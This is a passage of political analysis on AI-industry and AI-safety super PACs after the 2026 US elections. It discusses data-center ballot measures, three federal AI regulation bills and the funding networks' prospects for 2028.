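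Voters were much clearer on the ballot measures, voting against data centers in 40 of 41, Stan reports. The measures, in ten states, would restrict construction in various ways, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) says the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

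All of this could have happened without a safety super PAC. Public First's platform doesn't include limits on data centers, and people can object to a noisy one nearby without a national group prompting them. The 2024 YouGov poll also found that support for regulating AI was already growing, before either network existed.

The super PACs most plausibly affected how people understood the issue. They gave reporters and candidates a story about rich AI executives trying to buy elections, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spread that story with ads. Surveying voters about what they had heard about AI money, and when, could measure this effect. If interest in AI rose just as fast in places with no ads and little news about the networks, then the spending was more a response to public opinion than a cause of it.

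### The bills before Congress in December

Hashim thought the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

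The revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan appears to be the mildest of the bills, as it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given the speed of AI progress.

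The spending doesn't clearly explain why either named sponsor, Trahan or Schiff, took an interest in the subject. Public First is not known to have supported either of them. Schiff doesn't face voters again until 2030, so in 2026 he had little reason to fear a super PAC or to need protection from one. He won his seat in 2024 after Fairshake attacked Katie Porter, one of his primary opponents, but that help doesn't seem to have made him friendly to the technology industry on AI.

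Trahan's change on state laws is the most plausible effect of the spending. The FRONTIER Act she introduced in July would have replaced some state rules, but the revised version leaves stronger ones in place. Carson's lobbying group ran ads in her district in June, which may have contributed, but her July bill still overrode some state rules, and unions and state legislators were also pressing her. Democrats had also won a House majority, so Trahan no longer had to offer Republicans as much to pass a bill there.

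Dated drafts would help separate these explanations. If Trahan dropped preemption before the election, pressure from allies is the more likely cause, but if she dropped it afterwards, the new majority is more likely. The ads came from a lobbying group, so even a clear effect from them would be weak evidence about super PACs.

The three proposals count against the strongest fears about Leading the Future. If its campaign against Bores had frightened Congress into silence, members probably would not have responded with bills that go further than the RAISE Act. The proposals are also some evidence against Anton Leicht's prediction that a costly fight would drive politicians away from AI. But they have only two sponsors, both with little to fear, whose actions don't show how the other 533 members reacted. There would be better evidence for Carson's view if members in vulnerable seats who had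 previously said nothing about AI sponsored such bills.

It is also too early to see what Public First's winners will do. Most of the challengers it helped don't take office until January 2027, when these bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Incumbents such as Ricketts and Celeste Maloy could have cosponsored them earlier. The list of cosponsors in the next Congress will be more informative, especially if Republicans whom the network supported sign on before the White House has approved a bill.

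### Plans for 2028

Neither large network appears to have published a detailed plan for 2028. Leading the Future still has money to spend, but it can no longer count on more from the Brockmans. OpenAI says it has no employee-funded PAC and has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. In June it promised to be transparent if that changes.

Some of the industry's effort is moving from elections to local politics. OpenAI is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on data center standards and to prevent moratoriums, according to Yildirim. The alliance expects to start in 2027 and is considering Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Indiana, South Carolina and Pennsylvania. This is a sensible response to the ballot measures, since they were local and a super PAC for congressional candidates could do little about them.

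Carson wants to keep fighting in elections. After the New York race he said, "We would welcome another fight like Bores," and named Rutinel's race in Colorado as a possible place for one. Leading the Future is not known to have taken part in that race. To mount a similar effort in 2028, Public First would have to raise more money for its super PACs, which had little left by the end of September.

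Tomorrow Together hopes to win over its own party, which suggests that it will look to the next presidential primary. Tech Oversight Project is already warning Democrats that returning to light regulation would anger their base and "cost us in 2028." New donors from the AI companies could fund either approach. The super PACs' year-end reports, due on January 31, 2027, will be the first indication of which donors are still giving.
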